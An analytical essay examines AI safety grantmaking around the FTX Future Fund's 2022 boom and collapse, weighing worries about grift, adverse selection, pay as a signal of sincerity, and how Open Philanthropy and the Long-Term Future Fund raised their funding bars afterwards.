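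When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen replied that it was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to", that the behaviour was not yet common, and that sincere applicants still far outnumbered the rest. CitizenTen had also written in the post that the problem "has yet to become an actual problem". People who cite the post as proof that fraudsters overran AI safety grantmaking in 2022 are claiming more than CitizenTen did.

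CitizenTen's main example of a tempting offer was the Atlas Fellowship, a programme to find and support talented high-school students, which received $5 million from the Future Fund through the staff-led route. A critic worked out the cost in *Atlas Fellowship: Why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each?*. The 100 awards of $50,000, 20 of $12,000 and 500 of $1,000, plus a $1 million fund for the students' projects, come to $6.74 million before spending on teachers, venues or travel. The critic guessed that, with those included, each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000.

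The critic acknowledges having applied to Atlas and been turned down, but still raises good questions. Older summer programmes had attracted very able students without paying them $50,000. The critic's friends who were fellows said many of the winners had parents who could already afford college. Perhaps $25,000, or even $5,000, would have attracted nearly the same applicants.

Defenders answered that $50,000 frees a young person to try unusual things that even rich parents may not pay for. One compared the award with the Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects. Another commenter found the comparison odd, saying that Atlas required its fellows to spend the money on academic expenses. If that is right, CitizenTen was also wrong to call the award "no strings attached". A third commenter said the fellows they had met were "extremely high calibre", but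 admitted that the sample was unrepresentative.

None of this shows that students lied to get in. There is better evidence for a separate complaint, that Atlas paid too much to people who didn't need it. This generosity didn't depend entirely on FTX, since Open Philanthropy gave Atlas another $1.8 million in December 2022, the month after the collapse. Atlas later closed. According to barkbellowroar, a forum user who summarised its closing letter, the reasons included changes in the funding landscape and programmes that had less impact than expected.

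Rumours about Atlas also show why hearsay should be treated with caution. The critic had heard that it spent $10,000 on a coffee table. It emerged in the comments that the table had cost about $2,200 and that Lightcone had since bought it from Atlas at the listing price. A $2,200 coffee table may still be a silly purchase, but the rumoured price was more than four times the real one.

### Why a few pretenders might matter

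Ben Kuhn made the more theoretical case in *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or epistemics, but grift*. He thought grift would do most of its damage later, as it spread. If half of a movement's money went to people who didn't share its aims, he wrote, this would naively only halve its effectiveness, which is bearable in a field where the best projects are many times better than the average one. But people who care only about money and power have an advantage in getting them, because they pursue nothing else. They prefer colleagues who won't expose them, and they have reason to distort the information that reaches whoever is in charge. Honest people find such places unpleasant and leave. Without countermeasures, Kuhn expected the share of grift to drift towards 100 per cent.

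One commenter thought even this understated the problem. In their view, a group that is half grifters would accomplish far less than half as much as an honest one, because grifters benefit when nobody can tell who is doing real work. Everyone, including the honest members, would end up with a very poor understanding of what was going on. Kuhn accepted the point and changed his title.

The commenter was drawing on Zvi Mowshowitz, whose essays on "moral mazes" describe how large organisations go wrong in this way. Mowshowitz feared that people in effective altruism were similarly learning to satisfy the movement's measures of success instead of its purposes. This can happen without fraud, as when a physicist who wants to continue the same research adds a paragraph about existential risk, believes most of it, and gets a grant meant for something else.

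The Future Fund's staff saw some of this, and complained that many applications to the open call seemed "relatively shoehorned" into the fund's areas of interest. This is better evidence than anything in CitizenTen's post, because it comes from people who had read the applications. But the complaint is about applicants, most of whom the fund turned down, and it doesn't show how many of the shoehorned applications were funded.

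Kuhn admitted that his evidence was thin. He had heard several people repeat what others had supposedly said about how easy the money was to get. He had also spoken to someone with substantial funding from one or more very large donors, who conceded that the project was a poor fit for those donors' stated priorities. That is the closest thing to a documented case in any of these posts, and Kuhn expected even that project to do a great deal of good if it succeeded.

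Some readers also disputed his prediction of a slide towards total grift. They argued that a grifter might get a first grant but would need results to get another, and that anyone who only wanted to scam people could make more money elsewhere. The first objection is weaker in AI safety, where results take so long to appear that a grantee may be able to win a renewal with just a confident progress report.

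Trevor Klee (2022), a biotechnology entrepreneur, said in *The FTX Future Fund needs to slow its charitable spending way down* that getting involved in effective altruism had become a great way to get a large pot of money. Klee admired the fund's aims but asked it to cut its giving drastically until it had a better idea of how to spend wisely. The post appeared on 30 September, six weeks before FTX went bankrupt.

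Klee's two examples were a competition offering up to $500,000 to anyone who changed the fund's mind about the risks of AI, and a regranting scheme, run by Clearer Thinking, with up to $500,000 for projects that would significantly improve the future. Neither award was obviously easy to get. A prize for changing an expert's mind is hard to win by repeating what the expert already believes, the behaviour CitizenTen feared. Still, people talk about half-million-dollar prizes, and those who hear about one may conclude that the funder has more money than it can use.

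### How an applicant pool goes bad

The worry behind all these posts is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it is least meant for. This can do a lot of harm even if the funder never lowers its standards.

Suppose a funder approves half of its sincere applicants and a fifth of its insincere ones. If 100 sincere and 5 insincere people apply, it makes 50 good grants and 1 bad one, so 2 per cent of its grants are bad. If word spreads and the number of insincere applicants rises to 100, while the number of sincere ones stays the same, the same reviewers applying the same standards make 50 good grants and 20 bad ones, so 29 per cent are bad.

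The ratio of bad grants to good ones equals the ratio of insincere to sincere applicants, multiplied by the ratio of their chances of approval. Here insincere applicants have a 20% chance of approval and sincere ones 50%, so the second ratio is 0.4. With 5 insincere applicants for every 100 sincere ones, there are 2 bad grants for every 100 good ones, and with equal numbers of each, there are 40.

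The funder's overall approval rate has fallen from 49 per cent to 35 per cent, so it looks stricter to an outsider even though its grants have become much worse. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the open call's 4 per cent.

Repairing the damage is hard. To bring the share of bad grants back to 2 per cent, the reviewers would have to approve only 1 in 100 insincere applicants instead of 20. They could demand more references and longer forms, but these put off honest people too. If tougher checks cut the approval rate to 5 per cent for insincere applicants and 30 per cent for sincere ones, the share of bad grants falls to 14 per cent, but the funder loses 20 good projects. CitizenTen opposed tighter standards for much the same reason, and also opposed tests of loyalty to the movement, which the best liars would pass.

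If Kuhn is right about information, the share of grants going to insincere applicants grows over time. Suppose the 20 successful pretenders write glowing references for each other, and this raises the funder's chance of approving an insincere applicant from 20 to 40 per cent. In the next round, with the same applicants, 44 per cent of grants go to insincere ones.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many applicants in 2022 were insincere, so the example only shows what could happen. If CitizenTen was right that sincere applicants far outnumbered insincere ones, the funders were probably still near the 2 per cent end, though large awards and easy applications would both have pushed them towards the other end.

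Honest but weak projects cause a related problem. Linchuan Zhang, a part-time grantmaker at the LTFF, described several real cases in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), with details changed to protect the applicants. One academic proposed what sounded like a new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said that it was common there. Another applicant had taken an earlier grant, produced nothing, and never explained why. In some cases Zhang found credible evidence of serious misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data. Perhaps the most common reason for rejection on his list was that the LTFF had funded the person before and the results were mediocre.

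Funders rarely publish their reasons for turning people down, so a rejected applicant can apply to another funder that doesn't know about the earlier decision. Some donors told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had backed projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them and they could provide the money faster. In several of those cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

The same thing can happen with 100 regrantors. If a weak project has only a 5 per cent chance of convincing any one of them, and its founder approaches ten who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The one who says yes will tend to be the one who has overrated it most. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, calls this the winner's curse: thinking better of a project than your peers do is evidence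 that you are wrong. The Future Fund's central screening would catch a dangerous project but not necessarily a weak one. Its secrecy about the regrantors did make it harder for founders to try them one after another.

Zhang's list also includes a warning against too much caution. He once had mild concerns about an applicant and began to investigate, but then learned that another funder had already paid without checking as carefully. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true, so the other funder was right to move quickly and his own caution would have been a waste.

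### The case for quick decisions

The fund's best example of speed was a grant to a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor read the student's paper on the treaty banning biological weapons and recommended funding the student to work full-time on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down an offer from a law firm. If the decision had taken three months, the student would probably have taken the law firm job.

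Zhang gave the general argument in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022). Some applications are plainly good or plainly bad, and more research doesn't change the decision. The rest are borderline. A few of those could turn out either very good or very harmful and deserve a long look, though more investigation often fails to settle the question. Most would do a modest amount of good whatever happens, so it hardly matters whether the funder approves them. Zhang thought grantmakers should spend the time they save on finding excellent projects and persuading people to start them. He was unhappy about this because he felt applicants deserved more careful attention than they got.

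The argument for light checking is convincing for small grants. Suppose a $20,000 project would do up to 10 per cent more or less good than the best other use of the money. The right decision then gains at most $2,000 worth of good, less than the cost of a week of an expert's time. For a $5 million project with the same uncertainty, the right decision could be worth $500,000, which would pay for a lot of checking.

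Of the Future Fund's 168 regrants, 110 were under $50,000, and together those cost about $2 million. It would have been foolish to spend a week investigating each of them. But 11 regrants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million, about three-quarters of the money. If the fund also approved those on a regrantor's recommendation and a quick check for harm, Zhang's argument is a much weaker defense of the fund. The published figures don't show how much extra attention the large regrants got.

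Supporters of fast giving also say that a good funder should expect many failures. Some funders call this hits-based giving, and *Our grantmaking process*, one funder's account of its methods, compares it to venture capital, where a few successes pay for many losses. A comment on Zhang's 2023 post gives the example of 100 projects, of which one is worth 1,000 units, four do 100 units of harm each, and 95 do nothing. Funding all of them yields 600 units. Screening that stops all four harmful projects but has a 50 per cent chance of also stopping the valuable one lowers the expected total to 500. Screening therefore makes things worse in this example, at least if the money spent on the 95 projects that did nothing had no better use.

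With a different mix, screening does better than funding everything. If two projects are worth 1,000 units each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything loses 1,000 units, while the same screening process has an expected gain of 1,000. The commenter believed that the first mix was closer to the truth and that the best projects often look unpromising at first. Another reader was less sure, because a startup investor can lose only the investment, while a bad grant can fund a spokesman who puts people off or someone who is careless with dangerous information.

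On this reasoning, the fund was right to spend its limited checking time on possible harm. Kuhn's argument matters most here. A bold funder can ignore a pretender who merely wastes a grant, since he is like the 95 duds. But if he makes it harder for everyone to recognise honest work, he belongs with the harmful projects, and a check for legal and publicity risks probably won't find him.

Admirers of the Future Fund often compared it to Fast Grants, which gave money to Covid-19 researchers within days, but Fast Grants had much less influence over its field. As one commenter on Beckstead's post pointed out, it was tiny beside the US National Institutes of Health, which spends more than $40 billion a year. If Fast Grants chose badly, the ordinary system of scientific funding carried on. The Future Fund was becoming the largest funder in its field, so the way it made grants would shape what people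 in that field thought they had to do to get money.

A funder that decides quickly can check later whether it decided well. One reader of the June update suggested comparing applications that had just passed the fund's threshold with those that had just missed it. Since the two groups were nearly the same at the start, a difference in what they achieved a few years later would show what the money had added. The fund had also assigned some people at random to its different regranting schemes, which would have allowed another fair comparison. Its staff planned to review regranting systematically once the trial ended in the autumn, but they resigned in November.

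## Did easy money distort people's careers and judgement?

Grant applicants can sincerely believe what they write and still believe it partly because it helps them get funding. This bias is harder to detect than the pretending that Kuhn and CitizenTen worried about, because the applicants aren't hiding anything. It could also have affected many more people, since most applicants seem to have been sincere.

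### Reasons not to doubt

Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, argued that the money had changed people's reasons for joining the movement. Joining used to mean giving away a good part of your income and putting up with people who disliked the ideas, so anyone who joined had probably thought hard about the arguments. By 2022 joining could bring flights, paid work and status, so it was weaker evidence that someone had done that thinking.

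Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student who reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, and asks how to get involved. If the student starts a longtermist group, organisations will pay for their time, fly them to conferences and give them whatever else they can use. No other student society offers such a good deal. Rosenfeld asked how long this student would spend looking for flaws in longtermism, and how likely they would be to walk away if they weren't quite sure. He had spoken to several organisers who weren't convinced of longtermism but followed the money by default.

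This can happen without anyone lying, because people tend to check an unwelcome argument more strictly than a welcome one. A student who reads one essay for longtermism and one against it may accept the first after a quick look and spend an evening finding flaws in the second. After a year of this, the student will be confident in longtermism and sincere about it. Rosenfeld was normally sceptical when friends in finance told him they worked at Goldman Sachs to improve the world, because the conclusion was so convenient for them. By 2022, longtermism was also convenient for many longtermists.

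AI safety is a bad field for this problem because people who are wrong take a long time to find out from their results. Rosenfeld pointed out that longtermism had both the most money and the weakest feedback of any part of the movement.

Rosenfeld also worried that if everyone else has a financial reason to agree with the few people who decide where the money goes, the movement relies on those few people's judgement. He thought it plausible that they were careful enough for this, but he wanted people to notice it was happening. Grantees may also find it hard to criticise how funders spend their money, because they would feel hypocritical or disloyal. He suggested that funders make clear when a grant doesn't depend on agreeing with them, and perhaps pay for more criticism of their own spending.

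AI safety grantmakers are often friends or former colleagues of the researchers they fund. In a discussion of Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a fund manager wrote that almost all the fund's grantees were "enmeshed" in the effective altruist, longtermist or existential-risk community. In a community this small, a researcher who annoys a funder may lose references and invitations as well as funding.

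A belief can be true even when people profit from holding it, and Rosenfeld thought longtermist careers were probably among the most useful available. One way to test his worry would be to check whether grant recipients became less confident about longtermism, or about the danger from AI, once the money had gone, but nobody seems to have done this.

### How frugality worked as a signal

Benjamin Todd, replying to Rosenfeld, said the movement had once used frugality as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, but that the signal no longer worked. MacAskill saw the same kind of signal in a diet of rice and beans.

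Such a signal separates sincere people from insincere ones only if the sacrifice is bigger than what an insincere person gains by joining, but no bigger than what a sincere person will accept.

Suppose a safety charity offers $50,000 to someone who could earn $80,000 elsewhere, so that taking the job means giving up $30,000. A sincere person who would give up as much as $40,000 to do the work accepts, while an insincere person who values the status and contacts at $10,000 declines. The charity therefore learns something about people's motives from who takes the job.

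Now the charity raises the salary to $70,000 and adds travel worth $5,000 to the employee. The sacrifice falls to $10,000, while the insincere person's gain rises to $15,000. Both people want the job, so taking it is no longer evidence of sincerity. The pay rise mattered more than the travel, which alone would not have attracted the insincere person because $15,000 is less than the original sacrifice of $30,000.

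This makes low pay look better than it is, because how much pay sincere people can give up depends on their circumstances. The table, which includes the perks throughout, adds a second sincere person who has children and no savings and can give up only $20,000.

| Salary | Sacrifice | Insincere (gains $15,000) | Sincere, with savings (bears $40,000) | Sincere, no savings (bears $20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
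| $35,000 | $45,000 | stays away | stays away | stays away |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | stays away | joins | stays away |
| $62,000 | $18,000 | stays away | joins | joins |
| $70,000 | $10,000 | joins | joins | joins |

At $50,000, the charity selects for having savings as well as for being sincere. Only a salary between $60,000 and $65,000 keeps out the insincere person and nobody else, and no real employer knows these numbers.

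Todd had noticed this problem but didn't think the loss of the signal was entirely bad. Frugality had filtered out people from poor backgrounds, people with dependants, and people who wanted an ordinary middle-class life and went to a big technology company instead. He suggested other things the movement could try to signal, including intense focus on the top priority, enthusiasm for working out how to do good, and willingness to attempt ambitious projects that might fail. Another commenter objected that people can enthuse endlessly about how to do good without ever helping anyone. Such enthusiasm also looks fairly easy to fake.

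His remaining suggestion, giving away 10 per cent of income or more, seems the best. If everyone on the $70,000 salary had to give away $7,000, the total sacrifice would be $17,000. That is enough to deter the insincere person in the table, but both sincere people could still bear it.

Sacrifice is also only a rough guide to the motives an employer cares about. Research led by Lucius Caviola on the general population found a correlation of only about 0.24 between willingness to give up resources for others and wanting to help in the most effective way, though one critic argued that the way the researchers built the two scales makes this figure hard to interpret. Someone happy to live on $35,000 may be very generous but not care much whether their project is the one that matters most.

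### Who changed course?

The best-documented group is student organisers, and their money came from Open Philanthropy, not FTX. In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel reported that the funder's new fellowship for people running university groups on effective altruism, AI safety and related subjects had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly. Open Philanthropy advertised $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time undergraduates in the United States, or about $22 to $40 an hour, with part-timers paid in proportion. According to Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*, the programme's grants from 2022 to 2024 totalled about $6.8 million.

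Bergal and Zabel knew the pay might attract people who didn't share their goals. They didn't mind this in theory, since they were "funding work, not feelings". But shared goals mattered in practice, because an organiser's results are hard to measure and someone who shares the goals is less likely to leave abruptly or quietly turn the group to another purpose. However, they had also heard many stories of low pay putting off promising people, some of whom went on to do less valuable things.

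To illustrate the trade-off, Zabel considered raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour. She thought this would be worthwhile if it made the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. For someone who works 10 hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise costs $4,500 a year, so each additional strong group would cost $90,000. That may be cheap if a strong group sends several good people into AI safety. But the 5 points were an assumption, and she explicitly left the risk of attracting the wrong people out of the calculation.

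Open Philanthropy later surveyed the organisers it had funded. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, reports that stipends increased their hours, their motivation and how effective they thought they were. The effect was "not enormous, but it was substantive", and some could not have organised without the money. By their own account, then, the money changed how students spent their time, though people who receive a stipend have an obvious reason to call it useful. These findings don't show whether it changed what they believed.

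Many organisers also said that other students disapproved of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention them. Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants at the end of 2024, mainly so that organisers would not have to defend them. Rose called it a difficult decision and cited Rosenfeld's post. Rosenfeld had by then joined Open Philanthropy, so criticising the spending had not stopped him from being hired there, but his case is not evidence about people who kept quiet.

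New independent researchers are harder to trace. Bergal and colleagues count 327 LTFF grants, worth $12.2 million, between January 2022 and April 2023, though some went to organisations or to causes other than AI safety. The average grant was about $37,000, enough for some months of research, so a researcher living on such grants has to keep applying for more. The LTFF supported one independent researcher, Logan Smith, with $40,000 every six months for two years.

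Bergal and colleagues report that applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022. They rose again to 90 a month in early 2023, after the collapse. Some of the later applicants had presumably lost the Future Fund as an alternative, and others may have become interested because of ChatGPT. Easy money could explain some of the earlier increase, but it is hard to attribute all of it to the boom when applications kept rising afterwards.

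A reader asked the LTFF what had become of the people it paid to learn new skills. The fund had nothing public to share, but its informal checks had been encouraging. Separately, a forum user spent about 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF. At least 14 were doing clearly relevant work, and the user couldn't work out what the other four were doing. The sample is tiny, but it doesn't suggest that many grantees came for the money and then left the field.

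A proper survey might settle more. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers people who passed through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, which is almost exactly the period in question. But only 46 per cent of the alumni answered, and people who had given up on the field had less reason to reply. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes the wider problem that applications, completed fellowships and job placements are fairly easy to count, while following people afterwards is much harder.

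There is even less evidence about people who left secure jobs. In 2026 a forum commenter recalled that many had quit to start AI safety organisations when FTX's money appeared, and wondered whether the number who came to regret a costly move was "maybe 100s?" By June 2022 the Future Fund had made 76 AI grants, more than 20 of them to students for a summer. To reach even 200 regretted moves, the remaining grants would have had to draw an average of nearly four people each out of jobs they later regretted leaving. The number could still be that high, because people also moved in the hope of money they had not yet received, but nobody has counted them.

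People can also regret a decision they made with sound judgement. The commenter thought these moves had seemed worthwhile on the information available. Someone who left a good job because a funder appeared to have billions may have reasoned well, even though the billions turned out not to exist.

People also made risky career moves when little money was available. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes giving up after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, with nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a former software developer's failed attempt, and advises readers to base their own decision on a good survey of people who have tried the switch. That advice is sensible, but such a survey is hard to find.

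### The case for competitive pay

Higher pay allows people who care about the mission but have no savings to take these jobs. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that willingness to work for less than the market rate is a poor guide to both altruism and suitability for the job. It quotes Karnofsky's observation from GiveWell that some people need substantially more money than others even when they believe strongly in the mission. For example, a 40-year-old with a mortgage may care as much about AI risk as a 22-year-old with rich parents but need a higher salary.

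Financial security may also make people more independent. *Remuneration in effective altruism* reports that it helped with taking risks. Telling a grantmaker that they are wrong is one risk worth taking, and a researcher with a year's savings can do it more easily than one who needs the next grant to pay the rent. In this respect, good pay counteracts one of the problems Rosenfeld worries about.

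Many people who can do technical safety research could also work for an AI company or another technology firm, so a safety group that offers half as much will lose some of them. The LTFF often offered new grantees roughly 70 per cent of what it expected them to earn in industry. A reader asked why it didn't match academic pay, since so much of the work was academic, and someone answered that professors also get prestige and tenure, which the fund could not provide.

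The 70 per cent rule preserves some of the old signal, but only for some people. If the fund thinks a researcher could earn $150,000 in industry, it offers $105,000. A researcher who would have taken the industry job gives up $45,000 a year, while one who would otherwise have started a doctorate on $40,000 a year gains $65,000.

*Remuneration in effective altruism* also points out that salaries influence which organisations people work for. If someone would do more good at a charity that pays less, the difference in pay draws them towards the less useful job. This is a reason for the lower-paying charity to raise its salaries, and also a reason to worry about the boom, when one cryptocurrency fortune could raise pay for longtermist work relative to other work. Some people may have moved to jobs that made worse use of their talents while sincerely believing the opposite.

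Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected to the end of the student stipends on different grounds. He argued that if the stipends were cost-effective, dropping them to look frugal means spending more to achieve the same amount of good. Another commenter replied that a student group exists to attract people to altruism, so a stipend that puts those people off is less cost-effective than it looks. Habryka's argument is right if the stipends were good value even after counting the people they put off, but Rose gives no figures to show whether they were.

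Posts were also scarce, even when money was plentiful. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* describes a survey of people interested in a course on AI safety. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only 2 of 61 said they would seek funding. Places remained scarce later. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, until it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Experience didn't necessarily help. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called entering the field the most complicated career move they had made.

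This competition suggests that not just anyone could drift into the field for an easy life. But it also weakens the case for high pay, since an employer with hundreds of applicants doesn't usually need to offer more, though it may if only a handful of them can do the work. Competition also puts pressure on candidates to agree, because someone who is one of 50 applicants for a post has good reason to sound convinced.

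### Would losing the money repair motives?

Suppose the charity in the table employs 100 people at $70,000, of whom 60 are sincere and have savings, 30 are sincere and have none, and 10 are insincere. If it cuts the salary to $50,000, all 10 insincere people leave, but so do the 30 sincere people without savings, because they can't afford to stay. The share of sincere staff rises from 90 to 100 per cent, but the charity loses three sincere people for every insincere one.

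The contraction was probably less selective than that. Funders mainly responded by making fewer grants and setting a higher bar for them, which doesn't sort people by motive. Someone with savings who loses a grant can keep working until the next round, while an equally sincere person without savings has to find another job. Location matters too. AI Safety Camp helped new researchers outside the Bay Area and London enter the field, but its organisers said in *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10* that they had run out of money and needed donations for stipends and salaries.

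People who kept their grants had fewer perks but probably became more dependent on one funder. In mid-2022, a researcher who had fallen out with Open Philanthropy could still apply to the Future Fund or one of its regrantors. Todd estimated that by early 2025 Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety and about 80 per cent of many organisations' budgets. When money is scarce, people have less reason to adopt a belief to get funding, but those who still have grants have more reason to please the remaining funder.

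A shortage of money also doesn't undo beliefs people have already formed. Someone who gave up a good career for AI safety in 2022 has a motive to keep believing in it even if the pay disappears, because otherwise the sacrifice was a mistake.

Some remedies are more precise than a shortage of money. One commenter on Rose's announcement proposed keeping stipends for students with financial need and capping them at ordinary campus wages. Poorer students could then still afford to organise, and nobody would have much reason to do it for the money. Dependence on funders would remain, and the obvious remedy for that is more independent funders, which FTX's collapse made harder to achieve.

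## Did the quality of grants improve after the money was lost?

After the Future Fund closed, Open Philanthropy was by far the largest longtermist funder left. It responded to the shortage by ranking nearly every longtermist grant it had made in the previous 18 months and deciding which it would make again. The ranking shows fairly clearly how far the funding bar rose, but not whether anyone had become better at choosing grants.

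### How Open Philanthropy set its new bar

The pause that Karnofsky announced in November 2022 allowed plenty of exceptions. Staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar, especially small ones. Open Philanthropy also promised to honour its existing commitments and to spare its main grantees harmful disruption. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Stern invited people who had lost FTX money to apply. At this stage staff had no exact bar to raise, only general guidance about which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

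The pause lasted until about December. In a January 2023 forum post, Karnofsky explained what had replaced the general guidance. Each team lead ranked the grants their team had made in the previous 18 months by considering which of any two they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky merged these lists, mostly deferring to the team leads. The merged list also included some grants by FTX's funders. Staff sometimes split a large grant, because a project's first million dollars may do much more good than its second.

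They then worked out what they could afford. They assumed that longtermist work would get 30 to 50 per cent of Open Philanthropy's money and that the money should last 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5 per cent, a funder that spends about 8 per cent of its initial capital every year runs out in 20 years, and one that spends about 5.5 per cent runs out in 50. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They decided to fund tier 4 and above, plus tier 5 under certain conditions, including that the grant took little time to investigate.

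About 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending over the 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70 per cent tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 per cent would have qualified under the new rules. He added that this did not make the other 45 per cent "bad". The bar had risen because other funders had less money and more people were doing work worth funding.

These are percentages of dollars, so they depend heavily on a few large grants. One reader counted 142 longtermist grants in the period, worth about $235 million, of which the ten largest made up $129 million. The largest was $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. If the reader's list matches Karnofsky's and that grant reached tier 4, it alone accounted for 17 of the 40 percentage points.

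The exercise improved how the staff made decisions in one respect. Grant investigators could now compare a new proposal with specific past grants they knew well, which is more demanding than consulting general guidance. But Karnofsky called the process "very messy" and meant it to produce quick guidance. He would have preferred to estimate how much good each dollar did, but earlier attempts had not produced recommendations he trusted. He had no good answer when a reader asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before.

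Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers, and one reader understood that it had not told grantees theirs either. People from Lightcone and the research group Rethink Priorities were happy for it to publish their tiers. Someone from the Atlas Fellowship also volunteered, then withdrew the offer because readers would probably misinterpret the tiers. Others objected that people would treat a quick rating of one grant as a verdict on a whole organisation. These are reasonable objections to naming grantees, but not to publishing a total for each funder. Karnofsky's list contained both Open Philanthropy's grants and some of FTX's, so he could have used it to compare how well the two funders had chosen, at least in the opinion of Open Philanthropy's staff. He reported only Open Philanthropy's figures because he thought they would be easier to interpret.

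### The LTFF's bar rose and fell with its bank balance

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold. Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*, published in August 2023, gives the threshold as 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 at the time of writing. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the increase to 2.5 would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, assuming that managers had scored consistently.

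The acceptance rates for the later periods come from Bergal and colleagues and from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The 2021 figures come from *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues). A desk rejection is a rejection without a full review.

| | Late 2021 | January 2022 – April 2023 | May 2023 – March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
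| Threshold | 2.0 | 2.0, then 2.5 | 2.5 to at least 2.9, then lower |
| Accepted, excluding desk rejections | 54% | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Accepted, including desk rejections | not published | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Grants paid | 34 | 327 | 141 |
| Money paid | $2.1 million | $12.2 million | $5.4 million |

The fund's acceptance rate roughly halved after May 2023, but a little over half of the fall came from the fund deciding more applications each month. Before then, it made about 20 grants a month out of roughly 55 decisions. Afterwards it made about 75 decisions a month, so its acceptance rate would have dropped from 37 to 27 per cent even if it had kept approving 20. An influx of hopeless applications doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the share that the fund desk-rejected fell from about 25 to 19 per cent.

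These figures also show no sign that the LTFF became less selective during the boom. It accepted 54 per cent of seriously considered applications in late 2021 and 50 per cent over the next 16 months, most of which came before the collapse.

The threshold went up several more times in 2023 because the fund itself was running out of cash. Zhang and colleagues put the peak at around September. Donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million by the 13th of that month, according to an update to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, and Open Philanthropy's matching offer raised this to $3.3 million. By spring 2024 the threshold was back at roughly its early 2023 level. The fund meant its threshold to rise and fall with its funding. It generally didn't save money from one year to the next, so it would respond to a windfall by looking for more applications and lowering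 the threshold.

### What the LTFF stopped funding

Zhang and Parikh illustrated the funding bar with invented grants, each combining details from real applications. They listed which grants the fund would add as its budget for the next six months grew.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | A grant the fund would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | well above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science graduate to look for new ways that advanced models fail ($55,000) |
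| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months for a physics doctoral student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A Spanish translation of a series of blog posts on the "most important century" ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year of research for a computer science graduate whose earlier grant to learn machine learning safety had produced no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | Travel for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers don't think is particularly important ($2,000) |

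The $85,000 example gives some support to the view that standards were too low in 2022, since the boom-era threshold would have allowed another year's pay for someone whose first grant had achieved little. But the typical borderline applicant Zhang describes is more sympathetic. This is a student or recent graduate of a very good university who wants to do independent research and has shown real interest and above-average ability, but has done nothing exceptional yet. The median application of this kind would have just passed the old bar and just missed the bar of early 2023. The contraction therefore fell heavily on unproven young people, which probably raised the average grant's chance of success but also lost the field some people who would have become very good.

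The applications were also getting better. Zhang and Parikh explained that the fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months before November 2022 because too few applications cleared the old bar. By August 2023, enough applications cleared it to spend that much. Any improvement in the fund's grants therefore came partly from better applications, and that part would have happened under the old bar too.

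### Why a higher bar isn't better judgement

The funder in the earlier example has ten possible projects, which cost $1 million each and are worth from 10 units of good down to 1. If its budget falls from $8 million to $4 million, it keeps the best four of its eight projects. The average value per project rises from 6.5 units to 8.5, but the total falls from 52 to 34.

Even the higher average depends on the funder's ability to tell good projects from bad ones. If it can't, and picks four of the eight at random, it should expect a total of 26 and the same average as before, 6.5. A real funder's choices are better than random but not perfect. Zhang and Parikh admitted that the LTFF's scores were imprecise except near the threshold, because managers were mainly trying to decide whether an application would pass. The imprecision matters less when the bar rises only slightly, because the grants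 that lose out are then the ones near the threshold.

Suppose instead that two funders have $4 million each and have divided the best eight projects between them. The first funds the projects worth 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the second funds those worth 10, 8, 6 and 4. When the second goes bankrupt, its grantees apply to the first, which now funds the best four of the eight. The first funder's total rises from 24 to 34 on the same budget, without any change in its judgement. Its staff could correctly report that their grants had improved, although the total for the whole field had fallen from 52 to 34.

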